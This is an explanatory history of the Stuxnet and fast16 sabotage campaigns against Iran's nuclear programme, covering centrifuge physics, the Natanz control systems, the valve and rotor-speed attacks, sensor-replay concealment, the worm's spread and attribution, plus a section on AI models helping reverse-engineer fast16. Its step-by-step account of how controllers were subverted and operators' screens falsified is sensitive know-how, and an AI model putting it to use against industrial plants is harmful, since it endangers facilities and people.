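# Stuxnet and the precedent of covert state use of a new cyber weapon

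## Natanz, its centrifuges and the computers that ran them

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, a nuclear site in central Iran. Security researchers exposed it in 2010. Reporters have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) describes it as the first computer attack known to have done physical damage in another country. It remains the standard case of a state using a new kind of weapon in secret and then failing to keep it secret.

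### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, a lighter form whose atoms split easily and release energy. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. *How a Centrifuge Works*, a primer from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the usual figures as 3 to 5 per cent for a typical power reactor and 80 to 95 per cent for a weapon.

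The two forms behave alike in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by weight. Their nuclei differ in mass by only 1.27 per cent, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. Engineers first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, whose six fluorine atoms per molecule reduce the relative difference to less than 1 per cent. They then feed the gas into a centrifuge, a hollow cylinder (the rotor) that spins at very high speed in a vacuum. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. A slow circulation along the rotor carries the lighter molecules to one end and the heavier ones to the other, where small scoops draw off the product, which is slightly richer in uranium-235, and the tails, which are slightly poorer.

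A centrifuge's ability to separate light molecules from heavy ones depends mostly on its speed. Wood, Glaser and Kemp, writing in Physics Today (2008), give the separation between the axis and the wall as exp(ΔM·v²/2RT), where ΔM is the difference in molecular weight, v the speed of the rotor wall, R the gas constant and T the temperature. Iran's machine has a nominal wall speed of 334 metres a second, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010). At room temperature the formula gives about 1.07, so the ratio of light to heavy molecules is about 7 per cent higher at the axis than at the wall. The lengthwise circulation multiplies this effect, and centrifuges typically reach an overall separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5. In practice a machine's output grows with roughly the square of its wall speed, so designers want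 the rotor to spin as fast as its material can withstand.

A single centrifuge enriches uranium gas only slightly and handles only milligrams of it a second, so plants pipe many together in a cascade. Machines connected in parallel form a stage, and adding machines to a stage raises the flow. Adding stages raises the enrichment, because each stage sends its enriched product to the next stage and its depleted tails back to the previous one. At Natanz in these years, a cascade had 164 machines in 15 stages. Fresh gas entered at the tenth stage, which had 24 machines, and the product and tails left at opposite ends. Eighteen cascades, or 2,952 machines, made up a module.

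The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons. Most of the work of reaching weapons grade is in enriching natural uranium to reactor grade. A state that has done this can feed the reactor-grade uranium back through the same cascades and begin making weapons-grade uranium within days. Wood, Glaser and Kemp calculated that twelve cascades of 164 machines, supplied with reactor-grade gas, could produce 90 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year.

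### The IR-1 and its breakages

Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, is based on a European design of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for the European enrichment consortium Urenco, copied the drawings, built Pakistan's enrichment plant from them and later sold parts and blueprints on the black market. Iran received its first set in 1987. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist, judges that Iran never got the machine to run reliably. His *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) is the most detailed public reconstruction of the plant and the attack on it.

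The rotor consists of four aluminium tubes joined by three flexible steel bellows, and it turns at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. A long rotor has natural bending frequencies, and the IR-1 runs at a speed above some of them. Each time it spins up or slows down, it has to pass through those speeds, where it vibrates and may break. The aluminium gives way at a wall speed of 440 to 450 metres a second, about a third above normal. High pressure can also damage the rotor. A running machine holds only a few grams of gas, at close to a vacuum. If the pressure rises, more gas presses on the wall, and if it rises far enough, the gas turns solid there and throws the rotor off balance. Stuxnet's makers tried to damage the centrifuges first through pressure and later through speed.

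Centrifuges at Natanz broke routinely long before anyone outside the operation had heard of Stuxnet. Albright and colleagues reported that officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, put the failure rate at up to ten per cent a year. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that up to 20 per cent of machines crashed during the main plant's first phase of operation, but leaves open whether poor operation or an early version of Stuxnet caused the crashes. Iran tried to protect the rotors by running them at about 1,007 revolutions a second instead of the nominal 1,064. By the rule that output varies with the square of speed, this reduced each machine's output by about a tenth. Langner thinks Iran also lowered the gas pressure, and he estimates that the IR-1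 achieved at best half its theoretical output.

Langner argues that Iran tolerated these breakages because it could build the old IR-1 design on an industrial scale, faster than the machines crashed. That is probably right for the early years, but the supply was limited. The Institute for Science and International Security later estimated, in a report quoted by the Iran Times, that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. By then it had about 9,000 in place and had lost perhaps 1,000 to ordinary breakage. That left materials for a few thousand more, enough to absorb steady losses but not many large ones. The breakages also offered cover to a saboteur, since a modest number of extra failures would look ordinary.

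### Running a plant with broken machines in it

When a centrifuge crashes, most of the spinning rotor's energy turns into heat, and a pulse of hot gas rushes into the shared pipes, where it can wreck one machine after another. Iran therefore fitted each centrifuge with a vibration sensor and three valves, one each on the feed, product and tails pipes. When the vibration passes a set limit, the protection system shuts the valves within milliseconds, cutting the machine off from the rest of the cascade. Technicians can replace it later while the other centrifuges keep enriching.

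This created a new problem, because if several machines in one stage drop out before anyone replaces them, the pressure in that stage rises, and high pressure is what an IR-1 tolerates least. As a second workaround, Iran's engineers gave each stage an exhaust valve. When a sensor registers too much pressure, a small pressure controller opens the valve and vents gas into the dump system, a set of pipes and tanks that other enrichment plants keep for emergencies. Langner guesses that they developed this between 2003 and 2006, and he is more confident that Iran could not have kept enriching without it. The hall at Natanz, with its thick trunks of signal cable, reminded him of an intensive care unit, whereas Urenco had run essentially the same centrifuge with no such valves and very little instrumentation.

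Iran did not hide this system. The control-room screens showed each working centrifuge as a green dot and each isolated one as a grey dot, and official photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 show a screen with two grey dots. The system made the plant's safety depend heavily on computers. In each cascade, a computer could now close 492 isolation valves and keep 15 exhaust valves shut.

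### Controllers, laptops, screens and the air gap

Industrial controllers, also called programmable logic controllers or PLCs, ran the centrifuges. A controller is a small computer with no keyboard or display. It runs one program in a loop, which reads the sensors, calculates a response and sets the valves or motors. Stuxnet's code was written for two models from the German manufacturer Siemens. The larger, the S7-417, ran the valves and pressure sensors of the protection system for up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The smaller, the S7-315, controlled rotor speed in a single cascade through frequency converters, which are power supplies that set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its current.

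The evidence that Natanz used Siemens controllers comes mainly from the attack code. Iran never let IAEA inspectors see the control equipment closely enough to identify it, and Langner found no Siemens controller when he went through Iranian television footage frame by frame. Albright and colleagues provide some further support. They report that Iran bought Siemens controllers of the same general type in 2002 or 2003, and that the IAEA thought Iran had probably diverted them to the nuclear programme.

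Engineers write a controller's program on another computer, usually a Windows laptop running the manufacturer's software, then carry the laptop to the control cabinet, connect it to the controller and load the program. Operators in the control room monitor the plant on separate screens, which show only values held in the controllers' memory. Anyone who can rewrite a controller's program can therefore move the valves and also falsify the readings that operators see.

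Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, a physical separation that engineers call an air gap. This is common practice. The security company Symantec noted in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that the computers used to program controllers often have no link even to a plant's internal network. But people still have to carry laptops and USB sticks across the air gap to maintain the plant. Langner particularly emphasizes contractors, who were allowed to connect their own computers to the most sensitive equipment and whose security was much weaker than the plant's.

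An attack on a plant like this has to get through three layers. The outermost layer is the ordinary Windows computers in offices and engineers' bags, where the attacker has to spread the malware. A worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, may get in through a zero-day, a software flaw for which the maker has issued no fix, usually because the maker does not know of it. The second layer is the controllers, where the attacker has to change what the plant does without stopping it. Langner found that Stuxnet relied at this layer on features Siemens had deliberately built into its products, not on zero-days. A manufacturer cannot simply patch such features away. The innermost layer is the physical equipment. Programming skill does not help much here, because the attacker has to know which pressure or change of speed will break a particular rotor. The payload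 is the part of the malware that does the damage, as distinct from the part that spreads it.

### The dispute over the programme, 2002 to 2006

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference that Iran had secret nuclear facilities, including one at Natanz. IAEA inspectors first got in the following February. They found a programme much further along than they had expected, as the journalist Kim Zetter recounts in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, and at Natanz Iran was building two underground halls with room for 50,000 centrifuges. Iran said then and has said since that its purposes were peaceful. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had worked on a weapon until the autumn of 2003 and then stopped, but work continued on the enrichment plant, which was the harder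 part of making a bomb.

In October 2003, Iran agreed in negotiations with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. The two sides had left "suspension" vague, however, and Iran went on making centrifuge components, according to the *Iran Nuclear Overview* from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. That arrangement broke down in mid-2004. In November, Iran accepted a firmer one, the Paris Agreement, and agreed to suspend enrichment for as long as talks lasted. Hassan Rowhani, Iran's chief negotiator and later its president, afterwards said that Iran had accepted a suspension only in areas where it had no technical problems to solve.

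The talks collapsed in August 2005, when Iran began producing uranium hexafluoride at its plant in Isfahan. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* (2023), the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement that September and referred the case to the UN Security Council on 4 February 2006. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) reports that Iran fed gas into a single centrifuge at the Natanz pilot plant that February, and then into groups of ten and twenty. Iran completed a full cascade of 164 centrifuges in March. On 13 April it declared that it had enriched uranium to 3.6 per cent, and the inspectors' samples tended to confirm this. The large underground plant was still under construction.

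The United States and Israel had several ways to respond, none of them good. Talks were still possible. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* describes a Russian proposal to give Iran part-ownership of an enrichment plant on Russian soil. In June 2006 six powers, including the United States, offered Iran incentives to halt enrichment indefinitely, but Iran refused to suspend it. In December the Security Council imposed sanctions that banned transfers of sensitive nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of ten organisations and twelve people, but Iran was used to buying through smugglers.

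Air strikes could have destroyed the halls at Natanz but might not have ended the programme. A centrifuge plant uses little electricity and leaks almost no gas, and Wood, Glaser and Kemp estimated that a covert one could fit in a 500-square-metre building that satellites would not detect. If Natanz had been bombed, Iran might well have rebuilt it at a secret site.

That left sabotage, which was not a new idea. Albright and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with power units Iran bought in Turkey for its centrifuges. In Zetter's account, sabotage by software was meant to slow the programme long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations. Work on the software had started by 2005, before Iran had a complete cascade running.

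## 2005 to 2008: false weapon simulations and closed valves

In 2005, while Stuxnet was still in preparation, programmers finished another sabotage tool, fast16, which falsified computer simulations of nuclear explosions. It interfered with the design of a nuclear bomb, whereas Stuxnet interfered with enriching the uranium for one. Nobody outside the operation explained fast16 for two decades. In April 2026, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk of the American security company SentinelOne showed in *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026) that it corrupted scientific calculations. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* identified those calculations as simulations of nuclear explosions.

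### How fast16 falsified a simulation

A state that wants a nuclear weapon but cannot test one openly depends on computers to predict how a design would behave. Fast16 altered two commercial programs that can do this, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Most of their users simulate car crashes, the strength of metal parts, or other things unrelated to weapons.

The tool's two main components were a carrier, which installed and spread it, and a driver, which ran at the deepest level of Windows, between the disk and the rest of the computer. When Windows read a program into memory, the driver checked for the mark of a particular Intel compiler, the tool that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. If it found the mark, it compared the program's instructions with 101 stored patterns and replaced the ones that matched. It changed only the copy in memory, so the program file on the disk stayed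 the same.

The altered program still gave correct results for almost any job, such as simulating a car crash, because the inserted code for LS-DYNA changed them only when three conditions were met. The user had to have chosen one of three mathematical models that describe high explosives. One quantity in the simulation then had to reach five times its starting value, which happens only in a full detonation run. Finally, the simulation had to reach a density that, according to Symantec, uranium can reach only when an implosion compresses it.

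Once these conditions were met, the code gradually lowered the pressure that the program calculated inside the uranium. The reduction started from zero at the threshold density and increased in a straight line that would have reached 99 per cent at twice that density. At 5 per cent above the threshold, for example, the calculated pressure was about 5 per cent too low. The AUTODYN code worked in the same way but with several different slopes, some ending at a tenth of the true value and others at around 40 per cent. A cruder mechanism also cut a value to a tenth in one step and kept it there.

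Fast16's carrier copied itself to other Windows machines on the local network so that an engineer who distrusted a result and reran the simulation on another computer would get the same wrong answer. SentinelOne found that it spread through Windows' ordinary file sharing and relied on weak administrator passwords. It would not install itself on a machine that had any of 18 security products, and it ignored addresses outside the local network, so it was unlikely to spread where its makers had not intended.

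### What the engineers would have seen

David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, expects that the errors were small. He told Zero Day that a reduction of 1 to 5 per cent would not have looked odd on a graph, but would have convinced engineers that the explosives had not compressed the core enough. They might then have reworked their calculations or added explosive, and the next run would have appeared to fall short too. Albright thinks this would have wasted time and damaged morale. He doubts that the false figures were ever used in real hardware.

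Symantec is less sure, and leaves open whether users got false failures, false successes or results that made no sense. Fast16 changed one output, the pressure, without changing the related ones, so the simulation's results no longer agreed with each other and an expert might have noticed. When Symantec's researchers ran a tampered simulation, the material was compressed more than it should have been, presumably because a material under less pressure pushes back less. An engineer who looked at the pressure would then have seen a failure, but one who looked at the density might have seen a success.

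The order in which the attackers added the 101 patterns hints that the engineers noticed something. The patterns fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different version of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added a group for an older version after one for a newer version. Symantec suggests that the engineers saw strange results and went back to the older version, and that the attackers followed them. This explanation assumes that the attackers added the groups in the order they needed them, which nobody can confirm. If it is right, the engineers blamed the software without suspecting sabotage, and the attackers had a continuing source of information about what was installed on the engineers' computers.

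The two views can be reconciled because the reduction grew with density. The error would have been the kind Albright describes in a run that only just passed the threshold, and much larger in a run that went well beyond it. No outsider has a record of the actual runs.

### Who made fast16, and for whom

The best evidence about who made fast16 comes from a leak. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers, a group that nobody has publicly identified, released hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. One of them checked whether other hackers were already active on a computer that the NSA had broken into. It contained a list of driver names with advice for the operator, such as pulling back. For fast16 the advice was "Nothing to see here – carry on". Researchers have generally taken this to mean that fast16 belonged to the NSA, another part of US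 intelligence or an ally, according to Greenberg's *Newly Deciphered Sabotage Malware May Have Targeted Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026).

Markers in the code are weaker evidence. They come from a version-tracking system that Unix programmers used in the 1970s and 1980s. They are rare in Windows software from 2005, and SentinelOne associates them with long-serving engineers in government or military work. For *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, NPR asked the NSA and the CIA whether fast16 was theirs. Both replied that they had nothing to offer, and the Israeli military did not answer.

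The leaked list is strong evidence that the NSA knew about fast16 and wanted its operators to leave it alone, but it does not show which government wrote fast16. The list also suggests that somebody used the tool, because it covers drivers that operators might find on other people's computers. Guerrero-Saade also told NPR that he could not have found a sample if nobody had deployed it. This argument is less convincing because his sample may never have been on a victim's machine. It appeared in October 2017, six months after the leak, on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can have a suspicious file scanned, and Zero Day raises the possibility that one of the Shadow Brokers uploaded it.

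Most researchers who have studied fast16 think the target was Iran. Albright infers this from the timing, the access its makers must have had and the focus on uranium, though he does not exclude North Korea or Syria. Academic publications show that both simulation programs were in use in Iran in those years. Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk noted that North Korea's weapons programme also had unexplained failures at the time, and that a tool this elaborate was probably not made for a single job. But North Korea was then making its bombs from plutonium, which fits less well with the code's focus on uranium.

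The date on the code complicates the case for Iran, because Iran had stopped its weapons work nearly two years earlier if the 2007 US assessment was right. Israeli and German agencies believed the work had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, using only computer simulations and no explosive tests. If so, the simulations were most of what was left to sabotage. The attackers may also have started building the tool while the larger programme was still running, or misjudged how much of it remained. Overall, the evidence makes Iran by far the most likely target, but it does not show whether fast16 delayed anything there.

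### Decoding it, with and without AI

Guerrero-Saade found the sample in 2019 and could not work out what it was for. Analysts who glanced at it took it for a rootkit, software that hides deep in an operating system, usually to spy. In early 2026 Kamluk decided to use it to compare his own skill at reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its finished form) with that of AI models.

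Reports differ on how much the AI contributed. Zero Day reported that the two men used it to find out what the code did. According to Greenberg, five leading AI tools wrongly concluded that fast16 was a rootkit, and Kamluk found the answer himself. NPR adds that he then had the models check his work. The researchers' own account, reposted in Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, supports Greenberg and NPR. Working alone, the models of early 2026 made the same plausible mistake as most human experts. They were much more useful as assistants. With Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a job that had taken Kamluk three weeks took eight to ten hours, and a less experienced analyst could do it.

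That limit lasted only a few months. The team turned the investigation into an eight-stage test, in which each stage supplied new evidence that might overturn earlier conclusions. GPT-5.5 never got past the first stage. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished all eight in each of its three runs, though it made some serious errors and people reviewed its work at important points. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reported that two of six model families had completed the test by September.

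One of Sol's errors helped settle which program fast16 targeted. In April, SentinelOne had found fast16's patterns in two programs besides LS-DYNA: PKPM, which Chinese engineers use to design buildings, and MOHID, a Portuguese program that models water. Sol noticed the same matches and at first proposed that fast16 was a harmless compatibility tool. It then checked whether the matches added up to a working set of changes. They did in LS-DYNA, but in the other two programs they produced disconnected fragments, many of them triggered by routine compiler-generated code.

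*A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, treats PKPM and MOHID as deliberate targets and infers a plan to undermine a country's buildings and dams as well as its nuclear work. It also describes changes to the fifth or sixth significant digit that build up over time. Symantec's analysis weakens this reading, because it found far larger changes, and only in simulated detonations. Antiy also suspects that the United States timed the publication to unsettle Iran during a war, which is harder to test. Guerrero-Saade told NPR that he had contacted US and Israeli intelligence beforehand and met no objection.

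Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis from April, correctly reconstructed the falsification, in which fast16 left values unchanged up to a certain point, then reduced them linearly, then held them constant. But its author had not identified the target or the physical quantity involved, and wrongly guessed that fast16 made materials look stronger than they were so that parts would fail in use.

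### Why fast16 did not come five years before Stuxnet

SentinelOne's title puts fast16 five years before Stuxnet, and many reports have repeated this. Those five years run from when fast16's makers compiled it to when outsiders discovered Stuxnet. The gap is much smaller if both dates mark the same kind of event.

The three parts of fast16 carry compilation dates of 6 June, 19 July and 30 August 2005. In November 2005, according to Zero Day, Stuxnet's makers registered the internet addresses from which they planned to control it. They tested it in the United States early in 2006, before President George W. Bush approved the operation, and updated the code that May. It reached Iran in the autumn of 2007. Antiy makes the same objection to the five-year claim, noting that some of Stuxnet's resource files date from as early as 2003.

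Fast16 was finished about two years before Stuxnet went into use, but both were in development in 2005. If the same governments were behind them, they were parts of one campaign. Fast16 may still have been the first weapon of its kind to be used, though nobody knows when it was first used. Thomas Rid, who studies cybersecurity at Johns Hopkins University, told Greenberg that deceptive sabotage may have been part of state hacking from the beginning.

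### The valve attack

The first public trace of Stuxnet is a file that somebody uploaded to VirusTotal in November 2007. No one recognised it at the time. Symantec later matched it to Stuxnet, numbered it version 0.5 and described it in February 2013. *Symantec discovers 2005 US computer virus attack on Iran nuclear plants* (Arthur, 2013) reported the finding and dated the attack to 2005 in its headline, but the evidence for that year concerns preparation. The upload is the earliest sign that the software was in circulation. Also in November 2007, IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran was feeding gas into all 18 cascades of its first module at Natanz.

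Version 0.5 carried the valve attack, which targeted the Siemens S7-417 controller of the plant's protection system. Stuxnet's makers used that system's isolation valves to raise the gas pressure in centrifuges that were working properly.

Once the malicious code was on a controller, it placed itself between the plant's control program and the wiring to the sensors and valves. Most of the time it passed the signals through unchanged. Symantec estimated that the code could wait about a month for the cascades to reach steady operation. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop.

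The plant's control program received the old recorded readings, so nothing triggered it to intervene, and any command it gave no longer reached the valves. The automatic alarms and the screens used by control-room staff also showed a normal plant. The false data hid the damage that the valves were causing, whereas in fast16 the false data itself caused the damage.

While the recording played, the code closed valves. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that it isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade. According to Langner's reconstruction, these included every machine in the first two and last two stages, where the enriched product and the depleted tails leave the cascade. The code left all 24 machines in the feed stage open. Gas therefore kept entering but could not leave, and the pressure rose in the centrifuges that were still connected.

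The exhaust valves that Iran had added to each stage should have released this pressure. To keep them shut, the code changed the calibration of the pressure sensors. A sensor's raw signal is never quite accurate, so a small controller corrects it. Langner found that the attackers had overwritten this correction so that any signal, however high, came out as normal pressure.

An attack through one S7-417 would reach six of the module's 18 cascades and cut off 110 centrifuges in each, or 660 at once.

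The attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges together by letting the pressure rise until the gas turned solid inside the spinning rotors. Symantec found that the code instead waited until the pressure reached about five times its normal level or roughly two hours had passed, then restored normal control after a few more minutes and went back to waiting. Langner thinks the attackers probably also watched the vibration sensors so that they could stop before a catastrophe. The two analyses differ on how much risk the attackers accepted, since Symantec warned that the gas might already solidify at five times normal pressure.

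Langner thinks the attackers held back because destroying many centrifuges at once would have given the operation away. Iranian engineers would have taken the wrecked machines apart and found the cause fairly easily. Repeated high pressure would instead wear out the rotors, and the failures would look like the IR-1's usual breakages. Langner inferred this from the code, but it fits the attackers' efforts to hide each step.

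The same concealment makes it hard to tell whether the valve attack worked. No public record links any of the breakages in the main plant's first phase to version 0.5.

### Who carried it across the air gap

Version 0.5 spread poorly. It had no zero-days, and it copied itself by infecting the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. An infected file could travel on a USB stick, but somebody had to bring it to a computer that would later be connected to the plant's controllers.

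*Revealed: How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the US-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, published in 2019 by Zetter and Huib Modderkolk of the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, describes how an insider helped get Stuxnet into Natanz. According to its anonymous intelligence sources, the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help getting inside the site, and the AIVD recruited an Iranian engineer. He worked through front companies. The first failed to get the access it needed, but by the summer of 2007 he was entering Natanz as a mechanic. Over several visits, he reported on how the systems were set up so that the programmers could adjust their code, which they last changed on 24 September 2007. He then either put the software on the control systems himself with a USB stick or infected the equipment of an engineer who did so unknowingly.

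In January 2024, after a further investigation by Modderkolk, *De Volkskrant* identified the insider as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked for a transport company in Dubai and had an Iranian wife. The newspaper reported that the AIVD had recruited him in 2005 and that he might not have known exactly what he was delivering. He left Iran suddenly at the end of 2008 and died in a motorcycle accident near Dubai two weeks later, aged 36. The newspaper also reported that Dutch political leaders had not known their intelligence service was helping to sabotage another country's nuclear plant.

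This account calls for caution because its versions differ and none of the intelligence services has confirmed any of them. The 2019 version described the insider as Iranian, and the 2024 version described him as Dutch. There may have been two people, or the earlier sources may have been mistaken or have disguised his identity. In the 2024 version, van Sabben brought the malware in with a water pump. Langner objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet, which needs a Windows computer to run. The pump might have been van Sabben's reason for being on the site, with the software on a laptop or a USB stick, but that is not the story many outlets repeated. In Antiy's version, the Dutch service bribed engineers who maintained the Siemens systems.

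The technical evidence supports part of the story. The code spread so poorly that it needed a human carrier, knowingly or not, and fitting it so closely to the plant required detailed information from inside. The reported delivery in the autumn of 2007 also matches the November upload. None of this identifies van Sabben, whose role rests on *de Volkskrant*'s sources. By mid-2009, a few months after his death, the attackers had a version of Stuxnet that could spread much further by itself.

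## 2009 to 2010: the rotor-speed attack and the worm that carried it

Stuxnet's makers compiled a new version on 22 June 2009. It damaged centrifuges by changing their speed through the smaller Siemens controller, the S7-315, and no longer closed valves. It could also spread between Windows computers that had no Siemens software. Two closely related versions followed in March and April 2010, and researchers call all three versions 1.x.

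### The rotor-speed attack, step by step

An IR-1's rotor turns once for each cycle of the current from its frequency converter, so multiplying the frequency in hertz by 60 gives revolutions a minute. Symantec found three frequencies in the attack code: 1,410 Hz (84,600 revolutions a minute), 1,064 Hz (about 63,800) and 2 Hz (120). The second is the IR-1's nominal speed. Langner gives that speed as 63,000 revolutions a minute, relying on A. Q. Khan's confession.

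Once the code was on a controller, it read the converters' reports to check that the motors were running at between 807 and 1,210 Hz, as they would in a working cascade. It counted up to 60 reports a minute and needed 1,111,968 of them, which at that rate takes just under 13 days. After two more hours, it commanded the converters to speed the rotors up to 84,600 revolutions a minute. Fifteen minutes later, it returned control to the plant's own program.

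The counter then restarted from a lower number, so the next wait was nearly 27 days. The code then commanded the rotors to slow to 120 revolutions a minute and return to normal speed, which took 50 minutes in all. After another 27 days it sped them up again, and it kept alternating between speeding them up and slowing them down for as long as it stayed on the controller. If one Windows computer was connected to several infected controllers, the attack began on all of them as soon as the wait ended on any one.

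The stress in the wall of a thin-walled rotor is ρv², where ρ is the density of the metal and v is the speed of the wall. Going from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute (1,050 to 1,410 Hz) multiplies the speed by 1.34 and the stress by 1.80. Iran ran its machines at 1,007 Hz, and from that speed the stress would nearly have doubled. At 1,410 Hz the wall moves at 443 metres a second, which is within the range where the aluminium fails.

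The rotors probably never reached 1,410 Hz. Albright and colleagues noted that the code set one make of converter to accelerate by only 0.3525 Hz a second, which adds 317 Hz over 15 minutes. A rotor that started at 1,007 Hz would have reached 1,324 Hz in that time, and one that started at 1,064 Hz would have reached 1,381 Hz. Reaching 1,410 Hz would have taken 16 to 19 minutes. The stress would still have risen by about 70 per cent, and Albright and colleagues thought the rotors might break if they hit a bending frequency on the way up. Langner thinks it unlikely that the first run destroyed them, since the code switched to a different method a month later.

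The slowdown relied on resonance. No rotor is perfectly balanced, so it pulls slightly to one side as it turns. When it spins at one of its natural bending frequencies, these pulls reinforce each other and the rotor bends more and more. A rotor that crosses such a speed quickly usually survives, but every crossing is a risk. Slowing an IR-1 almost to a stop and spinning it up again takes it twice through every such speed below its normal operating speed. Gas left inside can also unbalance a rotor as it slows. This part of the attack, too, may have done less than the code specified. Albright and colleagues warned that the rotors might slow so gradually that they lost less than 200 Hz before time ran out, in which case they would have crossed few or none of the dangerous speeds.

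Stuxnet's makers left the plant's protection system working during these attacks, although they already had code that could disable it. Langner takes this as evidence that they again wanted a run of puzzling failures rather than the sudden loss of whole cascades. They also limited how long the rotors sped up, which fits his reading because a few more minutes would almost certainly have destroyed them.

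### What the operators saw

During the rotor-speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program. That program also updates the controller's memory, from which the control-room screens take their figures, so the screens kept showing the speeds from just before the attack. Many accounts instead describe Stuxnet replaying recorded sensor data to the control room while the centrifuges sped up and broke, but the 21-second recording was part of the valve attack. Langner, who had himself made the replay famous in a TED talk, calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

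Old speed readings were enough to hide the attack from operators because a centrifuge's speed should not change in normal operation. Nobody adjusts it by hand, and an operator who saw the same number for an hour would have had no reason to worry. Pressure is watched more closely, and the plant's control system constantly adjusts it.

Symantec's dossier instead describes Stuxnet recording the earlier frequencies and feeding them to the monitoring software through altered functions on the Windows computer. Like Langner's analysis, it places the 21-second recording in the valve attack, and according to both, operators would have seen normal speeds. If Langner is right about the controller's memory, any replay of frequencies was an extra precaution.

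To stay hidden, the code also switched off the converters' warnings. If an engineer used an infected laptop to inspect the controller's program, Stuxnet showed a clean copy. It suspended part of the program that may have handled emergency shutdowns, so operators who noticed a problem might not have been able to stop the machines safely.

Langner considers the rotor-speed attack crude compared with the valve attack. An experienced engineer with the right diagnostic tools would eventually notice that a control program had been suspended for up to an hour. An infected monitoring computer also queried the controllers every five seconds for data that should not have been there, and in Langner's laboratory this traffic was impossible to miss. Staff might also have heard the attack, since 164 centrifuges slowing down together would sound different from 164 at full speed, though people in the cascade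 hall wore ear protection.

### How the worm spread

The new version still travelled in Siemens project files, but its makers added several other routes. The worm copied itself to USB sticks and ran when somebody used the stick on another Windows computer. In June 2009 it used Autorun, the Windows feature that opens programs on a removable drive, and from March 2010 it used a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. Within a local network it spread through shared folders, the print service, a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and computers running Siemens's monitoring software, which had a default password. Copies on the same network also passed updates to each other, so a newer version could reach computers with no internet connection.

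Symantec counted four zero-days in the worm and knew of no earlier malicious software that had used so many. The shortcut and printer flaws helped the worm spread, and the other two gave it fuller control of computers it had already reached. *Stuxnet 0.5*, Symantec's comparison of the versions by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, found only the printer flaw in the version of June 2009. The makers added the other three later. A security magazine had published the printer flaw in April 2009, but Microsoft did not fix it until September 2010.

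The stolen certificates were also a later addition. Companies digitally sign their drivers so that Windows can check who made them. Stuxnet's drivers from June 2009 were unsigned. In January 2010 somebody signed one with a certificate belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company, and another driver later turned up signed with a certificate from JMicron, also Taiwanese. The two companies' premises are close together, and Symantec suggested that a thief had physically entered both.

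The makers did set some limits on the worm's spread. It deleted itself from a USB stick after its third infection. It spread only through networks and drives that its current host already used, rather than trying random internet addresses as an ordinary worm might. It was also set to stop infecting new computers after 24 June 2012. These precautions would have made sense if the infected computers had stayed on closed networks, but most belonged to people who worked with others and could pass the worm on to them.

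### Ten infections in five companies

Stuxnet also left researchers an unusually good record of its spread. Each time it infected a computer, it added the time and the computer's name and network to a log inside itself, then carried the log to the next computer, so anyone with a copy could trace that copy's path back to its first infection. By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 copies, which recorded about 12,000 infections. All of these traced back to ten initial infections in five organisations, each with a presence in Iran.

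Symantec did not name the five. *Stuxnet* (2014), the Russian security company Kaspersky's analysis of more than 2,000 copies of the worm, identified them from the network names in the logs. Four were firms that built or supplied industrial automation. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, which had developed and tested the IR-1 centrifuge, though Kaspersky could not rule out another company with a similar name.

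| Version compiled | Organisation | Initial infection |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2009 | Foolad Technic | 23 June 2009 |
| 22 June 2009 | Behpajooh | 28 June 2009 |
| 22 June 2009 | Neda Industrial Group | 7 July 2009 |
| 22 June 2009 | Control-Gostar Jahed | 19 July 2009 |
| 1 March 2010 | Behpajooh | 23 March 2010 |
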